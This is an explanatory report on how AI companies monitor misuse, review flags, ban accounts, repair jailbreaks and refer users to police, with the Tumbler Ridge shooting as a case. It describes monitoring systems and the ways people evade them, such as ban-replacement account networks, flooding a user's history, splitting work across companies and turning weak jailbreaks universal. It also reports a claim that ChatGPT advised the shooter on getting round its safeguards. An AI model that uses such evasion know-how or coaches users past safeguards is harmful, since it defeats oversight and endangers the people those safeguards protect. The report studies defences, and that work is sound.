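Investigators also use information about the account. In the cases from September 2026, Anthropic mentions disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards, rented servers that disguised the user's location, and accounts created shortly before use. In one case, the logins came through proxies (servers that pass on traffic and hide its origin) that a banned group of accounts had also used. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic has also built behavioural fingerprinting systems that look for suspicious patterns in API traffic.

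Most of these signals are weak evidence on their own, since many honest people use a VPN or a virtual card. A connection with a banned account is stronger evidence, but even that can mislead. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were developing drone software, and eight of the nine had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

### Following a project across sessions and accounts

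Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) reports that by April 2025 investigators were using Clio, hierarchical summarisation and classifiers together. One of their cases was a commercial operation that used Claude to decide when more than 100 social media bots should like, share or comment on posts. Two 2026 research projects extend this approach, one by looking for patterns in real time and the other by tracking what each user has obtained.

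Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that can intervene while an attack is still under way, described in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. It gives each new request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model processes the most suspicious ones together to classify whether they belong to one attack. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

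Brown and colleagues hid simulated cyberattacks among harmless conversations. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, their monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and wrongly refused 1.47% of harmless conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 55% at the same error rate. But that error rate means 14,700 refusals per million harmless conversations, and it is almost 30 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's January 2026 weapons classifier would have refused. A company would probably have to set a stricter threshold for refusal and catch fewer attacks. Brown and colleagues also found that their monitor's advantage shrinks as the amount of harmless traffic grows very large.

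Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, keep a running checklist for each user. Experts first list the components that a particular attack requires. For phishing, these might be a fake login page, an email template and instructions for hosting the page. After each session, a model reads the AI's answers and records a 1 for every component they contain and a 0 for the others. It ignores the user's messages, because users can lie about their reasons. The system then combines the sessions:

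$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_m$$

Here $v_j$ is the list of ones and zeros for session $j$, and $\lor$ means "or", so the total $V$ has a 1 wherever at least one session does. If Monday's session gives (1, 0, 0) and Thursday's gives (0, 1, 0), the total is (1, 1, 0), or two of the three components. The system flags the user once the share of components present reaches a chosen level. Harmless sessions in between don't lower the total. But a web developer who builds login pages and writes password-reset emails for different clients could gradually accumulate the same components.

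In tests on 336 scenarios, this checklist method caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% when a model judged each session separately. A simpler method, which showed a model the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history, caught 72.0%, so most of the improvement came simply from looking across sessions. The checklist's advantage grew when an attacker flooded the history with copies of old messages. With 25 copies, it caught 66% of attacks, while the simpler method caught 43%.

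The attackers in these tests did not adapt to the monitor, and each used only one account. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment methods, devices or internet addresses as a next step. The checklist also covers only attacks that an expert has already broken into components.

### From one lead to a network

An investigator who starts with one suspicious account can look for others that share its prompts, connections or payment details. The investigator may also start with a type of user, as when Anthropic looked for biological research in 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions.

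A dating-app fraud shows why the surrounding evidence matters. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found that a China-based studio had used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people in chats with at least 25,000 real people across a network of over 20 apps. The studio advertised the service as fully human and charged users for messages. Its instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no exchange showed the deception or the charges.

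The studio's technical documents described a control that changed the apps' appearance while app stores were reviewing them, and differences in the apps' code that stopped the stores from linking them to each other. Anthropic also identified a server that carried the operation's traffic. The company banned a set of throwaway accounts and the accounts that the studio's employees held directly, and passed details to Apple, Google and other AI developers.

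Companies use investigators' findings to update their automated systems. After its weapons investigations, for example, Anthropic introduced new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. Anthropic can also add a finding as a new entry in the constitution it uses to generate training examples.

Clio helps correct existing classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often the classifiers flagged each group of conversations with how concerning Claude judged that group to be. The classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They also missed many translations of sexually explicit text.

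The procurement case is harder to turn into a rule for a classifier, because a rule that blocked requests for supplier quotes would stop many legitimate buyers. Watching for the same people to return, as Anthropic did, is more practical.

### What monitoring still misses

Anthropic excludes trusted organisations with zero data retention from Clio, even in safety investigations. One platform exploited this exclusion to serve life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, using a zero-retention service to hide their conversations. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and the scientists kept accessing Claude through partners with zero retention.

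Resellers make it hard to tell which activity belongs to which person. One account in Anthropic's investigations was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. A summary of such an account doesn't describe any one customer, and harmless requests from several customers could together meet a checklist's criteria for an attack. One customer's requests may also be scattered over many accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, resellers spread traffic across Anthropic's API and other companies' clouds. The Hacker News quotes Anthropic as saying that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and mixed attempts to copy Claude's abilities with unrelated customers' requests to avoid detection.

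Some users also divide their work between AI companies. The dating-app studio used Claude for its invented people, another developer's model to suggest replies for human workers, and a third model for pictures. The life-science platform sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. In such cases, no single company has the full record. Anthropic shares its findings with other developers, but it first has to recognise the part of the operation that used Claude.

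### The privacy objection

In offline monitoring, software scans the stored conversations of people nobody suspects of wrongdoing, and these conversations can include details about their illnesses, debts and employers. Anthropic's response to this privacy concern depends on whether it is using Clio for research or for safety investigations.

In research, aggregation protects privacy, and employees never see the conversations themselves. Clio leaves private details out of its summaries, discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and has a model remove any group whose summary still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final groups.

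For safety investigations, Anthropic drops Clio's minimum group sizes and final privacy check, because it wants to find individual accounts and act against them. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that staff can link these results to accounts, but that only a small number of authorised employees may view them. Summaries of a single user's activity have the same access restrictions as the original conversations. The audit in the Clio paper is therefore no evidence that the safety version protects privacy, and users have to trust Anthropic's internal controls. Good summaries should, however, reduce the number of conversations that employees have to open.

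Critics also question the protections in the research version. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical conversations. An attacker who knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom could recover their medical history in up to 65% of cases, though the success rate fell as the number of conversations grew. The attacker must also plant conversations in the data. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access.

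Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) describes a trial in which three outside groups used the tool to study Claude's use. The researchers received only aggregated results. Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the data it was publishing, and they identified nobody. Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but impractical, because an attacker wouldn't know in advance what the researchers were asking or when they would collect their sample.

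Annamalai and colleagues disagree. They argue that the outside researchers or their acquaintances could know those details, and that malicious users already send Claude very large numbers of conversations. They think only formal guarantees, which set mathematical limits on what the results can reveal, would be enough. Imperial's audit also did not cover Anthropic's internal use of the tool, including searches in which investigators trace results to individual accounts.

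## What happens after a flag, and how fast?

Real-time classifiers and offline monitoring both produce flags, and someone then has to work out which ones matter. For rare kinds of misuse, most flags are false positives, even if the classifier is very accurate.

Take an invented example. Out of 10 million conversations, 100 are dangerous. A classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags only 0.05% of the rest, so it produces 95 true flags and about 5,000 false ones. Its precision, the share of flagged items that really are violations, is:

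$$\frac{95}{95 + 5{,}000} \approx 1.9\%$$

A company that automatically banned every flagged user would ban about 53 harmless people for each dangerous one. But if 10,000 of the 10 million conversations were violations, as might be true of spam, about 66% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. Automatic enforcement is therefore much safer against common abuse than against rare threats.

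Suppose that people review the 5,095 flags, keeping 90% of the true ones and dismissing 98% of the false ones. About 86 true flags and 100 false ones remain, so precision rises to 46%. At ten minutes a flag, the review takes about 850 hours. The classifier had already missed 5 dangerous conversations, and the reviewers wrongly dismiss another 9 or 10.

More than half of the remaining cases are harmless, so a company that reported them all to the police would report more innocent people than dangerous ones. Another review with the same accuracy would leave about 77 true cases and 2 false ones, but only if the mistakes in the two reviews were unrelated. Two people who read the same violent short story may well misjudge it in the same way. Further review helps most when it adds new information, such as the rest of the conversation or the history of the account.

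### What reviewers decide

Reviewers at OpenAI can dismiss a flag, find a violation or escalate the case. When a conversation suggests violence, they also judge whether the user might carry it out.

OpenAI sends cases with signs of serious real-world harm to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the overall risk against structured criteria. Only a small share of cases reach this stage, and OpenAI does not list the criteria. When reviewers find an offence that warrants a ban, the company aims to cut off access immediately.

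According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company usually responds to a violation with a warning or a blocked answer, and bans users for "egregious behavior" only in a very limited set of circumstances. In its EU transparency report for 2024, OpenAI described an automated system that tracks each account's violations, warns the user, and may close the account after repeated misuse. Human reviewers typically judged the individual violations that could lead to closure.

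OpenAI has published little about how long any of this takes. Its EU reports give median times for acting on some complaints. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, "0 hours" means between 1 and 30 minutes, and the figure for a broad category is the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many complaints each subcategory contains. If the median time was one hour for 10,000 complaints of one type, 40 hours for ten of another and 60 hours for five of a third, the published figure would be 40 hours. OpenAI also counts warnings as suspensions, so the number of suspensions overstates how many people lost access.

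In September 2025, researchers at CCDH, a campaign group that studies online harm, tested how OpenAI responds to users' complaints. They posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and had two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders, then reported harmful content to the company. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of the 20 reports, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Someone may have read the reports without replying, and the test did not cover flags from OpenAI's own software. But the result gives some reason to doubt that users' complaints are a dependable backup for automated detection.

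### Who the reviewers are

OpenAI has said little about its reviewers. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'* quotes OpenAI's statement that threats to others go to "a small team" that can ban accounts. In its 2024 report, OpenAI described "human agents" whose work "internal experts" regularly check and correct. Based on that wording, the agents could be contractors supervised by OpenAI employees or employees themselves.

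Some of the material must be distressing. When a classifier flags a possible image of child sexual abuse, for example, a moderator has to look at it and decide whether it is illegal. Others read threats and plans for violence. OpenAI describes how it protects users' privacy during review, but it does not describe any protections for the reviewers, such as counselling or limits on how long someone does this work, so outsiders cannot judge how severe the strain is.

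### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes ban figures every six months. *Platform Security* (2025) covers the second half of 2024, and the August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting* cover the periods since then. The last two columns are calculated from the rounded totals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned per 100 appeals | Overturned per 1,000 bans |
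|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months. Appeals rose by about as much, but reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned people faster, or it may have become more willing to correct them. The totals don't show which, because Anthropic doesn't break the bans down by reason.

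The 11.4 million bans amount to about 63,000 a day. Reviewing each for five minutes would take more than 650 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. Software probably decides most of these bans, or staff confirm them in large batches. Yet a ban notice that a user in Georgia published in October 2026 suggested individual review. It described automated signals that were "reviewed by our team to confirm the system's findings", according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026).

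Anthropic overturned 0.37% of its bans in the first half of 2026, or about 42,000. The share of bans that were mistakes could be higher, because Anthropic can overturn a ban on appeal only if the user appeals, and many wrongly banned people may switch to another chatbot instead. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as those that somebody did, about 10.6% of all bans, or 1.2 million, would have been mistakes. That estimate is probably too high, because people who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. The true number could lie almost anywhere between 42,000 and 1.2 million, and the lower figure assumes that every reversal corrected a mistake.

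Some reversals may overturn decisions that were reasonable on the evidence available. For example, Claude is only for adults, and Anthropic disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the company reinstates users who then pass an age check. Anthropic doesn't specify whether its totals include these cases.

A rejected appeal doesn't prove that the ban was right either. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a recruiter describes losing a ChatGPT account after pasting in the CVs of candidates for offensive security jobs. The recruiter believed that the software had mistaken the candidates' skills for an attempt at hacking. OpenAI rejected the appeal with a standard message, and the recruiter doubted that anyone had read the appeal. Nobody outside OpenAI can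 check this story, but a classifier could easily make such an error. OpenAI said in its 2024 report that a human agent reviews appeals, but its more recent *Transparency & content moderation* says only that the company "may reassess" a decision.

Social media companies reverse a much larger share of appealed decisions than Anthropic's 10.6%. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of 165 million appealed decisions in the EU. The difference doesn't show that Anthropic is three times more accurate, because most platforms' decisions concern individual posts, and a company that rejected every appeal would have a reversal rate of zero.

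The same release reports that in the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies overturned 52% of the decisions by Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the cases they closed. People probably take only their strongest complaints that far, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary decisions. But it does suggest that a company's own appeals process leaves some errors uncorrected. The best way to measure how many bans are wrongful would be to have independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed.

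### Finding a jailbreak and repairing the safeguard

After a company bans the account of a user who discovered a jailbreak, the jailbreak still works for everyone else, so the company also has to repair the safeguard. It can start only once it knows about the jailbreak.

Anthropic gathers reports of jailbreaks in several ways. It runs bug bounties through HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside security researchers. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes one for new classifiers, meant to help Anthropic fix weaknesses before deploying them publicly. Its *Voluntary commitments* lists an email address for users' reports and an emergency alert system for employees. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login details, according to its 2025 report on safeguards against weapons misuse.

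Government testers supply some of the most useful findings. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes its work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute. The testers built software that gradually improves an attack and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into a universal one. Anthropic then used the result to strengthen its safeguards.

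Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, found that one example of a type of jailbreak could be enough to train a classifier against that type. For each of six known types, they had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations aimed at different harmful requests. They then fine-tuned a classifier of users' messages on these imitations and harmless messages.

This cut the success rate of the same types of attack by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified versions the classifier had not seen by a factor of more than 15. A jailbreak that had worked 60 times in 100 attempts would now work about once in 400, and a modified version about once in 25. An attacker who can keep adjusting the jailbreak therefore still has a reasonable chance of success.

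The researchers also tried simpler repairs. In one, a language model wrote rules to block particular patterns of text, which worked well against the original attacks but much less well against the modified versions. Generating more imitations of each jailbreak helped the fine-tuned classifier a great deal.

The experiment left out the hardest part of a real response, which is noticing that a jailbreak has succeeded. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognise one afterwards, but a company can't retrain a classifier on an attack that nobody has noticed. The experiment may also have underestimated how often the classifier refuses harmless requests, because the researchers trained it on harmless messages from WildChat and measured false refusals on the same collection. They acknowledge that this probably helped it.

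### The Fable 5 repair

The repair of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how the process can work under pressure. Anthropic released the model on 9 June with classifiers to limit its help with cyberattacks. Amazon researchers got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon described its findings to US officials on the night of 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

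The next day, the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then worked with the government to train a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

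The 18 days between the order and its removal are the clearest published measure of a repair, but they are only a rough guide to how long the technical work took, because they include the time Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent reviewing the evidence. Anthropic doesn't say when the new classifier was ready. The 99% figure applies to the specific technique in Amazon's report, and the 2024 research suggests that the classifier would catch a smaller share of modified versions.

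The repair also affected harmless users. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 already had an unusually wide "safety margin", meaning that Anthropic deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless to miss fewer dangerous ones. When the software blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

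The parties disagreed about how serious the original problem was. Axios' sources said Amazon had reached parts of Mythos that posed a national security threat. In its first response to the order, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic later reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, though it says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong.

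### Deciding which jailbreaks are urgent

Some reported jailbreaks don't get past the most important safeguards. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that he had only bypassed the model's own refusals and that the separate classifiers against the most dangerous uses remained in place.

To make such disputes easier to settle, Anthropic proposed a common scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. *More details on Fable 5's cyber safeguards and our jailbreak framework* sets out the draft, which Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Assessors score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could find out about it. The total determines a level from 0 to 4, each several times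 more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the result if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but may not lower it.

A jailbreak that gives an attacker no new capability gets level 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that affected widely used software and became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before any other tool could would have been serious. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would get level 0.

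According to Anthropic's account of its tests, Amazon's finding would also score at or near the bottom of the scale. Because Amazon helped draft the scale, it is more credible than one Anthropic had written alone. But its scores will still depend on who decides what other models can do, and outside assessors would be better placed to judge that when a developer's own product is under suspicion.

Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary protections immediately after it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. The promise sets no deadline for confirming a report or completing the repair, and both could take much longer than the preliminary protections. Attackers may need very little time; Peng and colleagues noted that people publicly broke one leading defence within hours of its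 release.

### Detecting users who come back

Account enforcement has a similar weakness, because a banned user can open another account. The operator who relayed life scientists' requests to Claude returned within days, and the attacker in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first.

Resellers prepare for bans. Anthropic describes "hydra clusters", networks of fraudulent accounts in which a new account replaces each one the company bans. Resellers' customers can also move quickly. Anthropic accuses the Chinese developer MiniMax of copying Claude's abilities through such accounts. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

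These networks also make ban totals harder to interpret. If a reseller lost and replaced 20,000 accounts every week, Anthropic would record 520,000 bans in six months from one operator. OpenAI's investigators have counted networks instead, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reported that they had disrupted more than 40 between February 2024 and October 2025. That count is a better measure of organised misuse, but it leaves out people who act alone.

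A company can look for returning banned users through the same account links its investigators follow, such as a shared payment card. Base rates are a problem here too. Suppose 10 million people open accounts and 1,000 of them are banned users. If one innocent person in 1,000 shares an internet address with a banned account, there will be about 10,000 false matches. Requiring a second, unrelated match that is equally rare would reduce these to about 10.

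Real signals are usually related, however. Colleagues may share both an office internet connection and a company card. Requiring two matches also lets a banned user escape detection by changing only one signal. A company that acts on a single match will catch more returning users but will also ban more of their colleagues and relatives.

Identity documents are harder to replace than email addresses. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company asks some users for a government-issued photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie, to help prevent abuse and enforce its policies. An outside company, Persona, collects and stores the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, such as during an appeal. Anthropic doesn't explain whether it compares a new user's documents with those of people it has banned. Even if it does, a reseller could recruit people with genuine documents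 to open accounts.

Users have complained that these checks led to wrongful bans. In October 2026, Meduza reported that Claude users had lost their accounts immediately after uploading Russian passports, even though some lived in countries where Anthropic offers the service. One said he was living in New Zealand on a four-year visa and had paid for his subscription two days earlier. Another appealed without success. Some users with Chinese passports passed the check, although Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China either. Anthropic's published policy restricts where people can use Claude and does not mention citizenship. The company had not commented on the complaints, so it is unclear whether the passports caused the bans.

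## When does a company report a user to the police?

A ban cuts off a user's access to the product, but someone planning to kill people is just as dangerous without it. A company that suspects such a plan has to decide whether to tell the police, usually based only on a written conversation and its own criteria. OpenAI has had to explain its criteria publicly because of a case in which it banned the user without telling anyone.

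### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. The software scans for misuse, including use that may further violence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Reviewers decided that she had broken OpenAI's rules, and the company closed her account. The reviewers also considered referring the case to the police but decided against it.

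O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave this account in a letter to Canadian ministers. O'Leary explains the second decision in one sentence, writing that from what OpenAI could see at the time, it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. O'Leary does not describe what the user had written.

The Wall Street Journal reported that she had described scenarios involving gun violence, and that staff debated alerting the police before deciding against it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a secondhand summary of press reports and court papers, repeats both points. O'Leary's letter confirms the review and its outcome but does not mention a debate, so the evidence for how close the decision was comes from press reports.

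The user then opened a second account. OpenAI's system for recognising people it has banned for violent activity did not detect her. The company found the second account only after the attacker's name became public, and then shared it with the police.

On 10 February 2026, when she was 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. She then killed herself. Police said she had also injured about 25 people.

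Within two weeks, news came out that OpenAI had banned her eight months earlier. Canadian ministers met the company on 24 February, and the letter followed two days later. In it, OpenAI said that under its revised criteria it would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. It also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of the thresholds its software uses to flag possible violence. That spring Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

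### What the lawsuits allege

The first lawsuits followed in April. Another 30 plaintiffs, including survivors, sued at the start of September, bringing the total to 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it left mediation, which he called inexcusable. His government filed its own suit in October.

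The victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attacker. The province argues that OpenAI could have prevented the attack by warning the police. These claims are unproven. They allege two separate failures. The first is that OpenAI did not tell the police about a user it had judged dangerous enough to ban. The second is that ChatGPT gave her harmful answers, which would be a fault in the product even if OpenAI had called the police in June.

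Much of the public evidence for the second claim comes from the magazine Mother Jones, which cited unnamed sources. It reported that ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter on getting round its safeguards and praised a weapon accessory she had made, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The judge in the case, Jacqueline Scott Corley, said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to a user who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues".

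OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively. According to Bot Mutiny, the company told the court that ChatGPT had refused the attacker over 1,800 times and had urged her to seek professional help over 500 times. OpenAI also said that she disliked the autumn 2025 updates, wrote that she would switch to another AI model, and then used ChatGPT over 90% less.

These figures suggest that the model often declined to help, which supports OpenAI on one claim. But they may hurt it on the other, because 1,800 refusals, even spread over a whole year, come to about five a day, a pattern that monitoring across conversations is supposed to detect. The reported total doesn't separate the two accounts, but OpenAI closed the first in June, so her complaints about the autumn updates presumably came from the second. If so, OpenAI's systems were refusing a banned user without recognising her.

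In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its lawyers said that any case belonged in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). On 7 December it filed another motion, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police and that its position differs from that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. Altman's apology doesn't contradict that argument, since a company can regret a lawful decision.

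In the main ruling so far, on 3 December, Corley found that OpenAI had not given sufficient reasons to seal the chat logs. OpenAI had cited the police investigation, a US law on stored communications and British Columbia's privacy law. Corley noted that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She allowed narrow redactions, including for operational guidance on weapons, and ordered the release of the amended complaints and related briefs on 8 December. A narrower request to seal the complete logs is still possible. Those logs would let outsiders judge what information the reviewers had in June 2025. Corley has not ruled on whether OpenAI was at fault.

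### The old threshold and the new one

The important change in OpenAI's standard for reporting users to the police is from planning to risk. In June 2025, OpenAI looked for "credible and imminent planning". Its present standard, published in April 2026, is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A plan normally has a target, a means and a time. OpenAI now says that its criteria are flexible because a user "may not explicitly discuss the target, means, and timing" of an attack but may still be about to commit one.

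Suppose one user writes that he will shoot his manager on Friday with his brother's rifle. He has supplied all three elements (a target, a means and a date), so either standard would lead to a referral. Another user spends six weeks writing about how much he hates his colleagues. He mentions that he has bought a gun, asks how earlier attackers were remembered, and starts giving away his belongings. Because he has named no person or date, a reviewer with a checklist would find only one of the three elements, but a reviewer asked to judge risk would probably be much more worried about him and could now refer him.

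The new standard should also be harder to evade. Someone who knows that a company looks for a date can avoid mentioning one, but would find it difficult to hide a general preoccupation with violence while talking about it every day.

The drawback of a flexible rule is that more harmless people will look like the second user. A novelist may spend six weeks writing in the voice of a resentful employee, and a teenager may describe in anger things he would never do. When the user gives no date, a reviewer has to judge from behaviour whether violence is imminent, and two sensible reviewers could easily disagree. People outside the company will also find it harder to tell whether it broke the rule. OpenAI has mental health and behavioural experts advise on difficult cases, which should help with consistency, but it hasn't published the criteria they apply.

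NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 998 and 911* proposes a stricter standard. Human reviewers would refer "credible, specific, and imminent threats of serious violence", and providers would decide what to do about content that is concerning but not clearly illegal. Requiring threats to be specific would restore much of what OpenAI has removed. The case of the user who is giving away his belongings would probably be left to the provider's discretion, and the Tumbler Ridge account might be too.

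Both of OpenAI's standards, and NYU's, use the word "imminent". This may be the most serious difficulty, because someone who moves slowly towards violence poses no imminent threat for most of that time. The attack came about eight months after the ban. If the attacker had no settled plan in June 2025, the reviewers may have correctly applied a standard that was itself inadequate.

A company can still refer a user later if it keeps watching, but a ban normally ends its view of the user. When OpenAI closed the account, it thought the danger wasn't yet imminent, and it lost its best chance of noticing if that changed. It could have regained that view only by recognising the second account. If a company instead leaves a suspected attacker's account open to watch it, the model might go on helping them. The remaining option is a less urgent kind of referral for users whom the company bans over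 violence and who seem likely to get worse.

According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI began refining its criteria with outside experts "several months" before 26 February 2026, so that work began before the attack. A company that lowers its threshold can review the cases that narrowly missed the old one, but the letter does not mention any such review. OpenAI's assurance that it would now refer the account cannot be tested, because the people who gave it already knew what the user had done.

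### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, a figure it disclosed on 30 October in a post about violence prevention. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the post omits which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to particular people, and how many led to arrests or charges. The post also gives no figure for any earlier quarter, so it is impossible to tell whether the flexible criteria have led to more referrals.

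The total is tiny compared with the number of users, which is in the hundreds of millions according to O'Leary's letter. If ChatGPT had 500 million users, 200 referrals would be one for every 2.5 million users. That rate is reassuring to anyone who fears mass reporting of private chats, but it doesn't show that the company referred the right people.

OpenAI's *Trust &amp; transparency* lists 620 government requests for data other than conversations, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. That is 794 in total, or about 400 a quarter. OpenAI now volunteers information to the police roughly half as often as governments ask for it, although one request can cover several accounts and the two figures are for different periods.

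Companies have reported requests for user data in more detail than referrals. Anthropic's table for the second half of 2025 shows that it received two requests for content, covering eight accounts, and complied with both. It received 20 requests for other data and provided some in seven cases. It received no emergency requests. A similar table for referrals would be easy to produce and would answer several of Rijo's questions.

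OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a report on violence prevention. The report will explain how OpenAI detects and investigates such cases, and include anonymised examples and "relevant data", though OpenAI hasn't said which data. Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country, numbers of bans or error rates, and that a promise to share "meaningful findings" lets the company decide what is meaningful.

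The most useful figures would be how many referrals the police followed up, how many they dismissed, and how many led to convictions. OpenAI may not have all of these, because police forces don't always report back. It does know how many cases its reviewers investigated in depth and then decided not to refer, and it could check those users' names against later news of violence. A count of referrals leaves out these cases, which include Tumbler Ridge.

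Outsiders also know little about who makes the final decision. In *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2026) argue that accountability for AI systems is diffused among executives and system designers. Their paper is about chatbot developers in general, but the point applies well to OpenAI's decision in June 2025, since the company hasn't said how senior the person who made it was. In November the same researchers published a paper through CIGI, a Canadian think tank, on what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta disclose.

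### What happened to people whom companies reported

OpenAI says its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". To support this, it linked to news reports of two cases.

One case concerns a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Investigators accuse him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. The accusations are unproven, and his lawyer says he is innocent.

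If he was in custody continuously until his release, the police arrested him around 20 June. OpenAI must have made the referral before then, so it can't be one of the 200 from July to September. The case is an example of what a referral can lead to, but it isn't direct evidence about the quarter's total.

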